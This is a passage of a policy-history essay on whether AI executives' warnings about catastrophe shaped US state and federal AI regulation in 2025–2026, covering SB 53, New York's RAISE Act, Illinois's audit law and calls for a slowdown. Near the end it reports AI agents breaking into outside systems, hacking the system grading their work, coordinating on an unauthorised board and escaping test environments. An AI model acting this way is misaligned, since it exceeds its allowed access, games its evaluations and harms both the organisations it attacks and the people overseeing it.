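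Amodei's article therefore only modestly supports the view that warnings spurred regulation. It gave the moratorium's opponents support from inside the industry, which the state officials and consumer groups could not provide. But the moratorium would very probably have failed without him, because so many Republican governors opposed it.

### Sacks and Clark

In October 2025 Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He compared people facing advanced AI to a child afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom, except that when the light goes on, the creatures are real. Sacks responded that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was damaging start-ups.

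Clark said he found the attack perplexing and defended thresholds that spare start-ups. Amodei then issued a statement emphasizing how much the company and the administration agreed on. He said that Anthropic preferred a national standard but had backed California's SB 53 because Congress had not acted. He also said the law spared companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic may still have expected to bear the law's costs more easily than another large developer.

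Sacks's claim about the frenzy probably greatly overstated how much regulation Anthropic's warnings had spurred. Lehane had already counted 781 state bills by March, six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the state laws that senators defended that summer concerned deepfakes, children and consumer privacy.

The dispute is better evidence about how much the warnings hurt Anthropic. An influential adviser to the president had publicly called the company an enemy of American start-ups, and it hoped to sell to the federal government. Amodei kept talking about danger after October 2025, when he could no longer expect it to bring only admiring press coverage.

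### The December executive order

After Congress again failed to agree on preemption, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold some broadband money from states with such laws. He told his advisers to draft a federal statute that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for child protection and some other areas.

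The order had little to do with catastrophic risk. It singled out a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination, and Trump justified it by citing competition with China and the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules, reasons that did not depend on whether Altman or Amodei was right about extinction.

State legislators kept passing AI laws despite the order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a law on the safety of frontier models, about a week after the order. Illinois legislators passed a transparency bill in 2026, with Anthropic's support. The administration set up the task force in January and in March sent Congress its recommendations for a federal law. The three company leaders were still asking for one that summer.

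### Money in the congressional elections

Leading the Future, a super PAC, began work in August 2025 with more than $100 million in promised funds. A super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which had campaigned against SB 1047, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who gave personally with his wife, Anna. The group wanted a single national framework for AI and opposed candidates who favoured stricter state rules.

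Brockman had helped write OpenAI's 2023 proposal for an international inspectorate. A person can consistently want global rules for superintelligence and think state laws are a mistake. But the inspectorate was hypothetical, while the super PAC's first target, Alex Bores, had sponsored an actual bill, the RAISE Act. Bores was a New York assemblyman running for Congress in Manhattan.

The advertisements against Bores largely avoided AI safety. They attacked him for having worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies the immigration authorities, although Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future. Bores said he had left the company over its immigration work. The focus on Palantir suggests that the strategists did not expect Democratic voters to punish a candidate for regulating AI.

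In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group led by former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican. The group supported AI safeguards and opposed preemption unless Congress replaced the state laws with something stronger. An allied super PAC paid for advertising supporting Bores.

The Democratic primary of 23 June 2026 was a poor test of what voters thought about frontier AI, because several well-known candidates were competing for an open seat and the most expensive attacks on Bores were about immigration. The campaign may have mattered more to other state legislators, who learned that sponsoring a safety bill could attract millions of dollars in hostile advertising, but also that supporters of such bills now had money.

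A large donation shows that a company fears a disaster only if a company without that fear would not make it. Suppose, with invented figures, that giving $20 million raises the chance of a strict testing law by two percentage points, and that the law would cost the donor $500 million in audits and delays. A company that thinks the danger remote and sees no other benefit would not give, because it would spend $20 million to add an expected $10 million (2% of $500 million) to its own costs. A company that fears a disaster might give, because the law would make one less likely. In that case the donation distinguishes the two companies, as education distinguishes workers of different ability in Spence's model.

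Suppose the law would also bring the donor $1.5 billion of business from rivals that could not comply. The net gain from the law would then be $1 billion, and 2% of that is $20 million, so the unworried company would break even. If it expected to gain more business than that, it would donate even if it had no fear of AI. Anthropic's gift is therefore convincing only to someone who believes that the laws it supported would not have brought it much business from competitors.

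The sum was also small for Anthropic. By June 2026 the company was worth $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026), or about 48,000 times the donation. The larger risk was probably political, since the company was paying to resist a policy that the president had personally ordered. The backers of Leading the Future also spent a lot of money, but their spending is evidence of how much they wanted lighter or more uniform rules, and less of how dangerous they thought AI was.

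### Amodei's January and June essays

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology," Amodei warned of biological weapons, AI systems that escape control, and dictatorships that AI makes permanent. His first legislative remedy was mild given these dangers. He wanted laws requiring developers to disclose their safety practices, with stricter rules to follow if the evidence called for them.

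He also criticised other people's warnings. In a passage quoted by Lawfare, he wrote that "some of the least sensible voices" had risen to the top of the debate in 2023 and 2024, using language that recalled religion or science fiction. He thought opinion had since swung too far towards celebrating AI's benefits. Distancing himself from the alarmists may have won him a hearing from sceptical officials. It also gave them a reason to think that much of the earlier alarm had been overblown, although he had signed the risk statement himself.

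Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei called for higher taxes on the wealthy, perhaps aimed at AI companies' profits. Fortune (2026) reported that he told billionaires they would get a bad version of such a tax if they did not support a good one. An executive who expects regulation could support a moderate safety bill for the same reason, whether or not the danger is real.

By June, Amodei wanted to go much further than transparency. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that the risks were "clearly here" and compared frontier models to airliners, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before they carry passengers. He proposed requiring a qualified third party to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a public agency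 or a private evaluator under government inspection. The government could then block a release or reverse it.

The proposal brought him back close to what he had asked of the Senate three years earlier.

| Date | What Amodei or Anthropic wanted the law to require | Power to stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Safety tests before release, some by outsiders | Recall or modification |
| July 2024 | A published safety protocol, with liability if a poor one contributed to a catastrophe | None before harm occurred |
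| January 2026 | Disclosure of safety practices first | None at that stage |
| June 2026 | Third-party tests for four dangers, security standards and prompt incident reports | The government may block or reverse a release |

Amodei gave two reasons for having asked for less in between. First, nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how the dangers would appear, so detailed rules might have missed them. He said that under Anthropic's own safety policy, requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort of complying. Second, transparency laws and controls on chip exports had "felt like all that was possible" politically. He said Claude Mythos Preview and its hacking abilities had changed both what was known about the dangers and what was politically possible.

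The argument from ignorance is respectable, and the political argument has some support, since disclosure laws did pass where SB 1047 had failed. But a legislator who heard the most worried of the large companies ask only for disclosure could reasonably infer that disclosure was enough for the time being. If Amodei privately thought it inadequate, his moderation may have reassured lawmakers more than his warnings alarmed them. He now thought even the policies that other companies were starting to accept were at least a year behind the technology.

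Alongside the June essay, Anthropic published a legislative proposal on testing and a policy framework for job losses. Amodei promised substantial money for them, as first steps "to signal our seriousness". Good Morning America (2026) reported a $200 million commitment to research on AI's effects on society. By the standard of the invented example, research money is a weak signal, because it can improve a company's reputation without subjecting its models to regulation. Support for a power to block releases is a stronger signal, because Anthropic's next model would be among the first to face it.

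Critics could point to the timing. Anthropic had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, and a few days later suggested in a blog post that the world might benefit from slower AI development, if developers in other countries agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg Government noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing". *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, charged that Amodei's fears "conveniently crush his competition". The article also conceded that being "the ultimate insider" made him credible to his audience, the same advantage that executives have under the view that their warnings spurred regulation.

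Amodei had asked that any power to block models be narrow and include safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Two days after he published the essay, the administration banned foreign users from Anthropic's newest models, which showed that the government could already block a model without the law he was proposing or its safeguards.

As the two companies prepared to sell shares, both chief executives softened what they said about jobs. Amodei, who had predicted that AI could eliminate half of white-collar jobs, now called AI a multiplier of output, according to Fortune (2026). He did not withdraw his warnings about mass death. In August he denied having been too negative and attributed the public's dislike of AI to "a crisis of trust", in which people suspect companies, governments and the technology industry. If he was right, people would be as suspicious of his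 proposal for government-supervised testing as of a company's promise to test itself.

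## State lawmakers who quoted the executives, 2025 to 2026

While Congress and the White House fought over whether states should regulate AI, three states passed safety laws for frontier models. Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. New York followed in December with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and Illinois in July 2026 with a law requiring independent audits. The sponsors often quoted the companies when arguing for these laws, and in New York they put a chief executive's name in a headline.

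### "Sam Altman is Right"

In the summer of 2025 Altman warned that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant". He complained that he had tried to "flash the warning lights" but that "the world is not taking us seriously". State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblyman Alex Bores, the sponsors of RAISE, responded on 31 July with a press release, New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes & AM Bores* (2025). Its headline was that Altman was right and New York had to pass their bill.

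Gounardes and Bores began by agreeing with Altman. "Sam Altman is right", they wrote, "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now." The call for regulation was their addition, since the remarks they quoted described a danger and people's neglect of it but did not ask for a law. They then offered RAISE as proof that somebody took the threat seriously. So that their case did not depend on one businessman, they also cited scientists, international bodies and the "godfathers of AI" who were giving the same warning. Finally, they accused big technology companies and venture capitalists of funding a disinformation campaign against the bill, and said they had no need for spin themselves because "Altman and other AI leaders are making the case for us".

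Hinton or Bengio could have supplied the warning about weapons, but only an executive's words could have embarrassed the industry's lobbyists as Altman's did. OpenAI had asked the federal government in March to protect it from state rules on frontier model security, so Gounardes and Bores were quoting its chief executive in support of the kind of law it wanted to avoid.

The press release does not show that Altman had changed either sponsor's mind. They had proposed the bill on 5 March, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, and both houses had passed it in June. They still had to persuade Governor Kathy Hochul. Altman's warning gave them a better argument for a bill they already wanted, which is a limited form of the effect we would expect if such warnings spurred regulation.

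In an opinion article, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores also cited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as saying that they were in a race in which every second counted. He argued that a company in such a race comes under pressure to skip safety steps if its competitors do, and that companies had already broken voluntary commitments. A lawmaker who accepts this argument has little reason to be reassured by a careful chief executive, because competition would put that executive under the same pressure.

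### What the other sponsors cited

Seven weeks before the Altman release, Gounardes celebrated the Senate's passage of RAISE without quoting any executive. *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* (Gounardes, 2025) cited the International AI Safety Report and OpenAI's tests. OpenAI had found that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. Gounardes added that many companies had promised to write safety plans but no law required them to.

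California's legislative staff drew on a wider range of evidence. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 16 July, devotes several paragraphs to experiments before mentioning in one sentence that company heads signed the risk statement. The staff cite Altman and Amodei for their forecasts of when AGI might arrive. They also describe an experiment from early in Amodei's career, in which his program learned to win points in a boat-racing game by driving in circles and catching fire.

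The companies' test reports had more effect on the bill. Google had reported that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks, and OpenAI had reported that its models would probably soon cross its high-risk threshold for biology. The staff noticed that both companies judged their models against thresholds, while the draft bill focused mainly on testing procedures and safeguards. Scott Wiener, who had written both this bill and SB 1047, agreed to require developers to publish their thresholds and say whether a model had reached them. This is better evidence of influence than a quotation in a press release, because the staff named the documents, explained what was missing from the bill and recorded the change.

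The executives can claim some credit for that, since their companies chose to publish the reports. But the staff took both passages from a report by a working group of independent scholars that Newsom had convened after his veto. The group supplied most of the structure of SB 53, and its judgement that the companies' results were worrying probably influenced a sceptical governor more than a statement from Altman would have.

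In September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, Wiener's office collected endorsements in the California State Senate's *What They Are Saying*. Stuart Russell, who had testified beside Amodei in 2023, pointed out that company leaders agreed with researchers that AI could cause catastrophes in the near future. He complained that, even so, the law required less of these companies than of sandwich shops.

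In Illinois, the sponsors talked more about events. At the signing, State Representative Daniel Didech said that an AI-inspired mass shooting and an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility had already happened. Dougherty (2026) reports in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* that Didech also alluded to Anthropic's warning about its Mythos model.

| Text | Executives' warnings | Company test reports | Company promises | Independent scientists | What carries most weight |
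|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gounardes on RAISE, June 2025 | None | OpenAI's biology tests | Safety plans | International AI Safety Report | The test report and the scientists |
| "Sam Altman is Right", July 2025 | Altman on biological threats | None | None | International AI Safety Report | Altman's warning |
| California committee on SB 53, July 2025 | The risk statement | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Safety protocols and risk assessments | Newsom's working group, Bengio's report | The working group, using the test reports |
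| Wiener's office on SB 53, September 2025 | Mentioned in general terms | Mentioned through the working group | Testing and safety protocols | Russell, the working group | The working group and the promises |
| Didech on the Illinois law, July 2026 | Anthropic on Mythos | None | None | None | Harm that had already occurred |

Altman's warning dominates one of these five texts. Sponsors choose evidence for a particular audience, so the table doesn't show what convinced them in private, but it suggests that they found a company's measurements at least as useful as its chief executive's fears, which are easier to dismiss as a mood or a sales pitch.

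### From promise to duty in California

Lawmakers used company promises differently from company warnings. If a company has promised to test its models, a bill's sponsor can argue that a law requiring tests would add almost no burden. A company that objects then has to explain why it made the promise. Wiener had tried this argument for SB 1047, but that bill also included duties that no company had promised to accept. He based SB 53 much more closely on existing practice. The July draft listed the companies' voluntary commitments among its legislative findings, the statements that explain why a legislature is acting.

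The promises could have reassured lawmakers enough to leave the companies alone. In Wiener's hands they became a first draft of binding rules instead. The law applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also have more than $500 million in annual revenue. A large developer must:

- publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and follow it;
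- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new model;
- send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally;
- give employees an anonymous way to report dangers.

All frontier developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert the relevant authorities within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. The law also protects safety staff who report dangers from retaliation. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation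 by a large developer.

The same committee's second *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) analysis, for a hearing on 11 September, lists several late changes that Wiener made to address opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million, a figure that Anthropic had suggested in its own proposal for a transparency law. They also removed whistleblower protection for contractors and the independent audits that would have started in 2030.

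A less conspicuous change to the reporting rules may matter as much. The July draft would have required developers to report to the state any theft of a model's weights, and the first time a model crossed one of the developer's own danger thresholds. By September, the bill no longer required them to report crossing a threshold, and they had to report a theft only if it led to death or injury, so the state might learn of a stolen model only after someone had used it to hurt people. Developers would still have to report a model that deceived them to escape their controls, if it did so outside a test and materially increased the risk of catastrophe. Wiener's office called that requirement the first of its kind in the world.

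Anthropic supported SB 53 before it was clear whether it would become law. It wrote that the bill would "formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow". If so, the law would require Anthropic to change little, and its support is weaker evidence that it feared a catastrophe than support for a burdensome bill would be. But Anthropic also argued that, without a law, companies with increasingly powerful models might cut back their safety programmes to compete. A company that backs a binding rule for this reason gives up its own freedom to cut back later, which is a real sacrifice if competition gets fiercer.

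The Chamber of Progress, a trade association, opposed SB 53 outright. Three others, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error. They also objected to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company could build a dangerous model too and citing the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Newsom's working group had made a similar point. The committee did not list OpenAI, Google or Meta as supporters or opponents, though OpenAI and Google had belonged to TechNet when it opposed SB 1047.

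### New York's law before and after Hochul's changes

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on computing power to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). It also forbade them to deploy a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Willkie's *New York State Senate passes RAISE Act to establish reporting requirements* (2025) explains. The attorney general could have sought up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Those sums are 10% and 30% of $100 million, the smallest maximum fines SB 1047 would have allowed.

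Supporters nevertheless presented the bill as modest. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quotes the argument that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law". That was true of the safety plans but much less so of the ban on deployment, because a company that promises to test a model has not agreed to let a court decide whether the remaining risk was reasonable.

Anthropic did not yet support the RAISE Act. According to Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark thought some of the bill's key definitions were "overly broad/unclear" and worried about its effect on smaller developers. AI Alliance (2025), writing on behalf of open-source developers and researchers, told legislative leaders that the bill would undermine New York's position as a centre of AI innovation.

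Hochul signed RAISE on 19 December 2025, after the sponsors had agreed to change it. New York governors often sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon revise it through a second bill, called a chapter amendment. New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the text of the amendment, repeals the article that legislators had passed in June and inserts a new one under the same name. Its legislative findings repeat, almost word for word, a sentence from SB 53's findings about how far collective safety depends on developers taking due care.

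The replacement dropped the ban on deployment, adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold, and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, a fifth of the time California allows, and requires large developers to register with the state. In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, the sponsors could fairly claim that their law went further than California's, but it was much weaker than their original bill.

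The sponsors quoted Altman's warning about biological threats in July to persuade Hochul to sign, but the law she agreed to omits the provision most relevant to that warning and cannot keep a dangerous model off the market. The quotation may have helped prevent a veto, but Hochul agreed to nothing that required taking the warning more seriously than California already had.

### Audits in Illinois

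Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions, thresholds and structure of the other two laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, after the House had passed it unanimously and only five senators, all Republicans, had voted against it.

The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* was the audit that Wiener had given up. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must let the auditor see unredacted versions of everything it publishes under the act, though it can restrict sensitive material to its premises and forbid note-taking. It must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days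 of receiving it.

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from companies reporting on themselves to independent verification. TechNet objected that Illinois was asking private auditors to make highly subjective judgements before any national standards existed. A year earlier, California's committee staff had recognised the shortage of qualified auditors, which is why their proposed audits would not have begun until 2030.

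OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. This was a considerable change for OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, a bill that required annual audits, on the ground that only the federal government should regulate frontier safety. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told an Illinois Senate committee in April 2026 that the federal government was still well placed to lead, but she also saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in creating "a de facto national direction of travel". OpenAI found three nearly identical state laws easier to accept than the patchwork it had complained about.

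The law was also fairly cheap for the companies at first. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) says developers already prepared for the California and New York laws will not need to spend significantly more for over a year. So OpenAI's support is better evidence that it had found a form of state regulation it could accept than that it had become more afraid.

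Anthropic's warning about Mythos may have helped the bill, since Didech could point to a company that had found its own product too dangerous to sell. But he had already included third-party audits in an earlier, broader proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, so the warning may not have given him the idea. Lawmakers were also reacting to attacks unrelated to Anthropic's announcement.

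Another bill in the same session would instead have rewarded companies for making safety promises. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), which Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, would have protected a frontier developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Writing company promises into law therefore does not always make the law stricter.

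### Did the promises limit the laws?

All three laws are less strict than SB 1047 would have been. The table also includes the version of RAISE that New York's legislature passed in June 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE, June 2025 | RAISE, as amended | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of models that use over 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers that have spent over $100 million training frontier models | Same as California | Same as California |
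| Release of a model with an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban | Forbidden | No ban | No ban |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | None | Only in an earlier draft | None | Every year from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

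A fine of $1 million is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company subject to SB 53's main duties, and a far smaller share for OpenAI or Google. SB 1047's maximum for a first violation would have been at least $10 million. The bigger difference is that SB 1047 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, even if the developer had carefully followed its own plan. SB 53 requires a developer to explain how it handles catastrophic risk but does not set a standard for how well it must do so. A developer can weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

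The promises limited what SB 53 requires of a safety plan. They probably limited RAISE as well, because Hochul's replacement text followed SB 53, which Wiener had designed around existing practice. New York's legislators had already voted to ban dangerous releases, but the ban disappeared when their law came to resemble California's. Newsom's earlier veto of a more demanding bill and pressure from trade associations for weaker rules also contributed.

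A law that holds every large frontier developer to Anthropic's practices still raises the standard for careless companies. Wang and colleagues had found, when they checked the White House commitments, that not all companies did what the careful ones did. The states also added duties beyond publishing a safety plan, such as reporting incidents to officials and protecting whistleblowers.

The Illinois audits go further still, but they check whether a company has followed its own plan. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped to shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could carry out every step in its plan, have an auditor confirm it, and still release something risky. He wanted outside experts to evaluate the models' risks and judge when they were ready for release. Altman and Amodei had asked the Senate for something close to this in 2023. From 2027, Illinois will also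 forbid large developers to operate a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is a much weaker requirement than the licence Altman described, because the statement mainly covers matters such as ownership and contact details.

### The lawmakers' joint statement

By September 2026 the sponsors thought their laws were not enough. On 3 September, in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) called on the companies to slow down together. The other signatories were Wiener, Didech and Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois bill's sponsor in the state Senate.

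The lawmakers asked all frontier developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, third parties would be able to verify compliance, and it would last until progress on safety had demonstrably overtaken the race to make models more capable. The lawmakers did not say how fast development should go, who should verify compliance or what should happen to a company that broke the agreement. The headline and text of Wiener's press release, California State Senate's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, described an agreement that outsiders would verify, but the joint statement asked only that it be "independently verifiable".

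This time the lawmakers cited reports of AI agents scheming to cheat on tests, hacking real companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software. They quoted no executives. Wiener's press release referred in particular to OpenAI agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board and broken into Hugging Face's systems. It also mentioned that OpenAI was unveiling GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach what the company classed as a "critical" level of hacking ability.

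Company employees had already helped build support for a slowdown. By late July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", to urge the US government to support an international system that could slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman also said he had discussed the need for a slowdown. The employees who signed wanted government action, whereas the state lawmakers wanted the companies to act first.

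The country's most active AI legislators asked for a voluntary commitment because they were alarmed by what the companies had built and doubted that legislatures could respond in time. They credited the companies with the necessary technical expertise, but also wrote that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. Reassured officials might accept a voluntary commitment instead of a law, but these legislators wrote that an agreement would not replace state, federal or international measures.

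Their own laws supported that doubt. As of 3 September 2026, only California's was in force. New York's was due to take effect in January 2027, and most of the duties in Illinois's law in January 2028. None of the three lets a state make a company train its next model more slowly.

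## The September 2026 call for a slowdown and the White House accord

Within a week of the state lawmakers' joint statement, the argument about extinction had spread far beyond people who follow AI policy. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Anthropic, resigned in a post on X, accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". He called for a pause in development so that developers would not lose control of superhuman systems. Axios reported that the post had drawn more than 110 million views.

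Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed him. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He also said that Anthropic had no plan yet for keeping superintelligence under human control. That matters more here than the odds he put on extinction, because the view that the warnings reassured lawmakers depends on trust in a company's experts, and Hubinger was one of them.

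In the invented example of the lawmaker, new trust in the developers cancelled the effect of a costly warning. Suppose Hubinger's admission instead lowered the lawmaker's estimate of the chance that developers could manage a grave danger from 0.2 to 0.05. The estimated chance of a grave danger that they cannot manage would rise from 0.24 to about 0.53 (0.56 times 0.95).

Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making an AI system's aims match what people intend), joined the company's board and its safety committee that same week. Like Coxon and Hubinger, he warned of the danger, writing that he expected people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment, and that most people could die as a result.

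### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. In *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, Berkowitz (2026) thought the essay was not necessarily a reply to Coxon but would have much the same effect.

Amodei gave two reasons for wanting AI to advance more slowly. He wrote that it had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. The incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face also alarmed him. The agents had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves for the group's success, and the agents also tried to hack the system grading their work.

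Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Like his 2023 forecast about biological weapons, this one has a time limit, and it can be checked in September 2027.

His plan had three steps, which companies and governments did not need to take strictly in order:

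- Embedded evaluators: each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess the alignment of both finished models and the training process. Amodei's example of such a team was METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.
- Democratic coordination: frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress".
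- Global coordination: the United States and other democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had. He was not proposing to halt training. He wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have learned much about the danger from such weak models, and he compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The models of 2026 could act as agents, deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them what goes wrong. He thought even an extra year or two, if used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

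Anthropic committed itself only to the embedded evaluators, who would let outsiders see whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace but could not slow development by themselves. Nobody had set such a pace, and Amodei needed his rivals to agree to one. He also needed the government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products risk breaking antitrust law. He acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would require government support. The central part of his plan therefore depended on an administration that had spent the previous year and a half opposing restrictions on AI.

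### The other company leaders and the United Nations

Musk quickly posted that "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk, though a rival, may have had something to gain from the endorsement. Altman then agreed on the need to pace frontier development and said that OpenAI would also give access to outside evaluators, a commitment the public could check. Hassabis backed a slower pace as well.

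Anthropic also called for government regulation, which counts against reading Amodei's essay as a plea for self-regulation. After the essay, Sarah Heck, the company's head of public policy, published a post proposing a national law that would require testing of frontier models and let the government block advanced models found to be unsafe. She also wanted the government to stop sales of the most advanced chips to adversaries such as China, which would slow Anthropic's foreign competitors.

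On 23 September Altman and Amodei took the warning to a United Nations (UN) Security Council meeting on AI. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press (AP) report, describes the two chief executives as sketching alarming scenarios in their essays, posts and UN speeches. They had said that the best American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent tests before release.

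The Security Council was a suitable place to seek the global coordination Amodei hoped for, because the United States and China are both permanent members. But either country can veto a binding resolution, and the American president had already rejected the warning.

### How politicians responded

On 14 September, two days after the essay appeared, Trump called talk of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. He denied that there was a danger, so his response fits neither the view that the warnings spurred regulation nor the view that they reassured lawmakers that the danger was real but being managed.

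David Sacks was just as dismissive, and blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Other Republican leaders responded cautiously, except for Josh Hawley, who by 10 September was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident. Hawley had questioned Amodei about Google's investment in 2023.

On the other side, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed banning superintelligence and creating a new federal department, and he invited senators to a briefing on AI's "extraordinary dangers". Neither Amodei nor Altman had asked for a ban. A senator who agreed with them about the danger could still think their remedy far too weak, and could reasonably cite Hubinger's admission that Anthropic had no plan.

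*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reported that Democratic governors were rushing to show that they took the warnings seriously. They were responding more directly to the executives than Hawley was, since his investigation concerned something OpenAI's models had done. But governors can show concern before an election without signing anything, so their response is weaker evidence of influence than the bills in California and New York, whose sponsors and staff quoted particular warnings in support of particular duties.

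### The summer's incidents as a rival explanation

Politicians had plenty of reason for alarm before Amodei wrote a word. The order of events makes it possible to rule out some of the influence that people might credit to his essay:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic disclose that models under test broke into other organisations' computers |
| Early August | Meta discloses a similar incident |
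| Late August | METR publishes an investigation of the Hugging Face incident |
| 3 September | The sponsors of the state safety laws call for an agreement on pacing, citing the incidents |
| About 9 September | Coxon's resignation becomes national news |
| By 10 September | Hawley is investigating OpenAI, and Anthropic has disclosed a further incident |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay |

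Hawley's investigation and the state lawmakers' statement both came before the essay, so it cannot have caused them. Incidents involving AI systems were reason enough for both, whether or not the lawmakers believed AI could cause human extinction. Mascellino counts four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and then got into other organisations' systems without authorisation. AP adds that AI agents had interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways.

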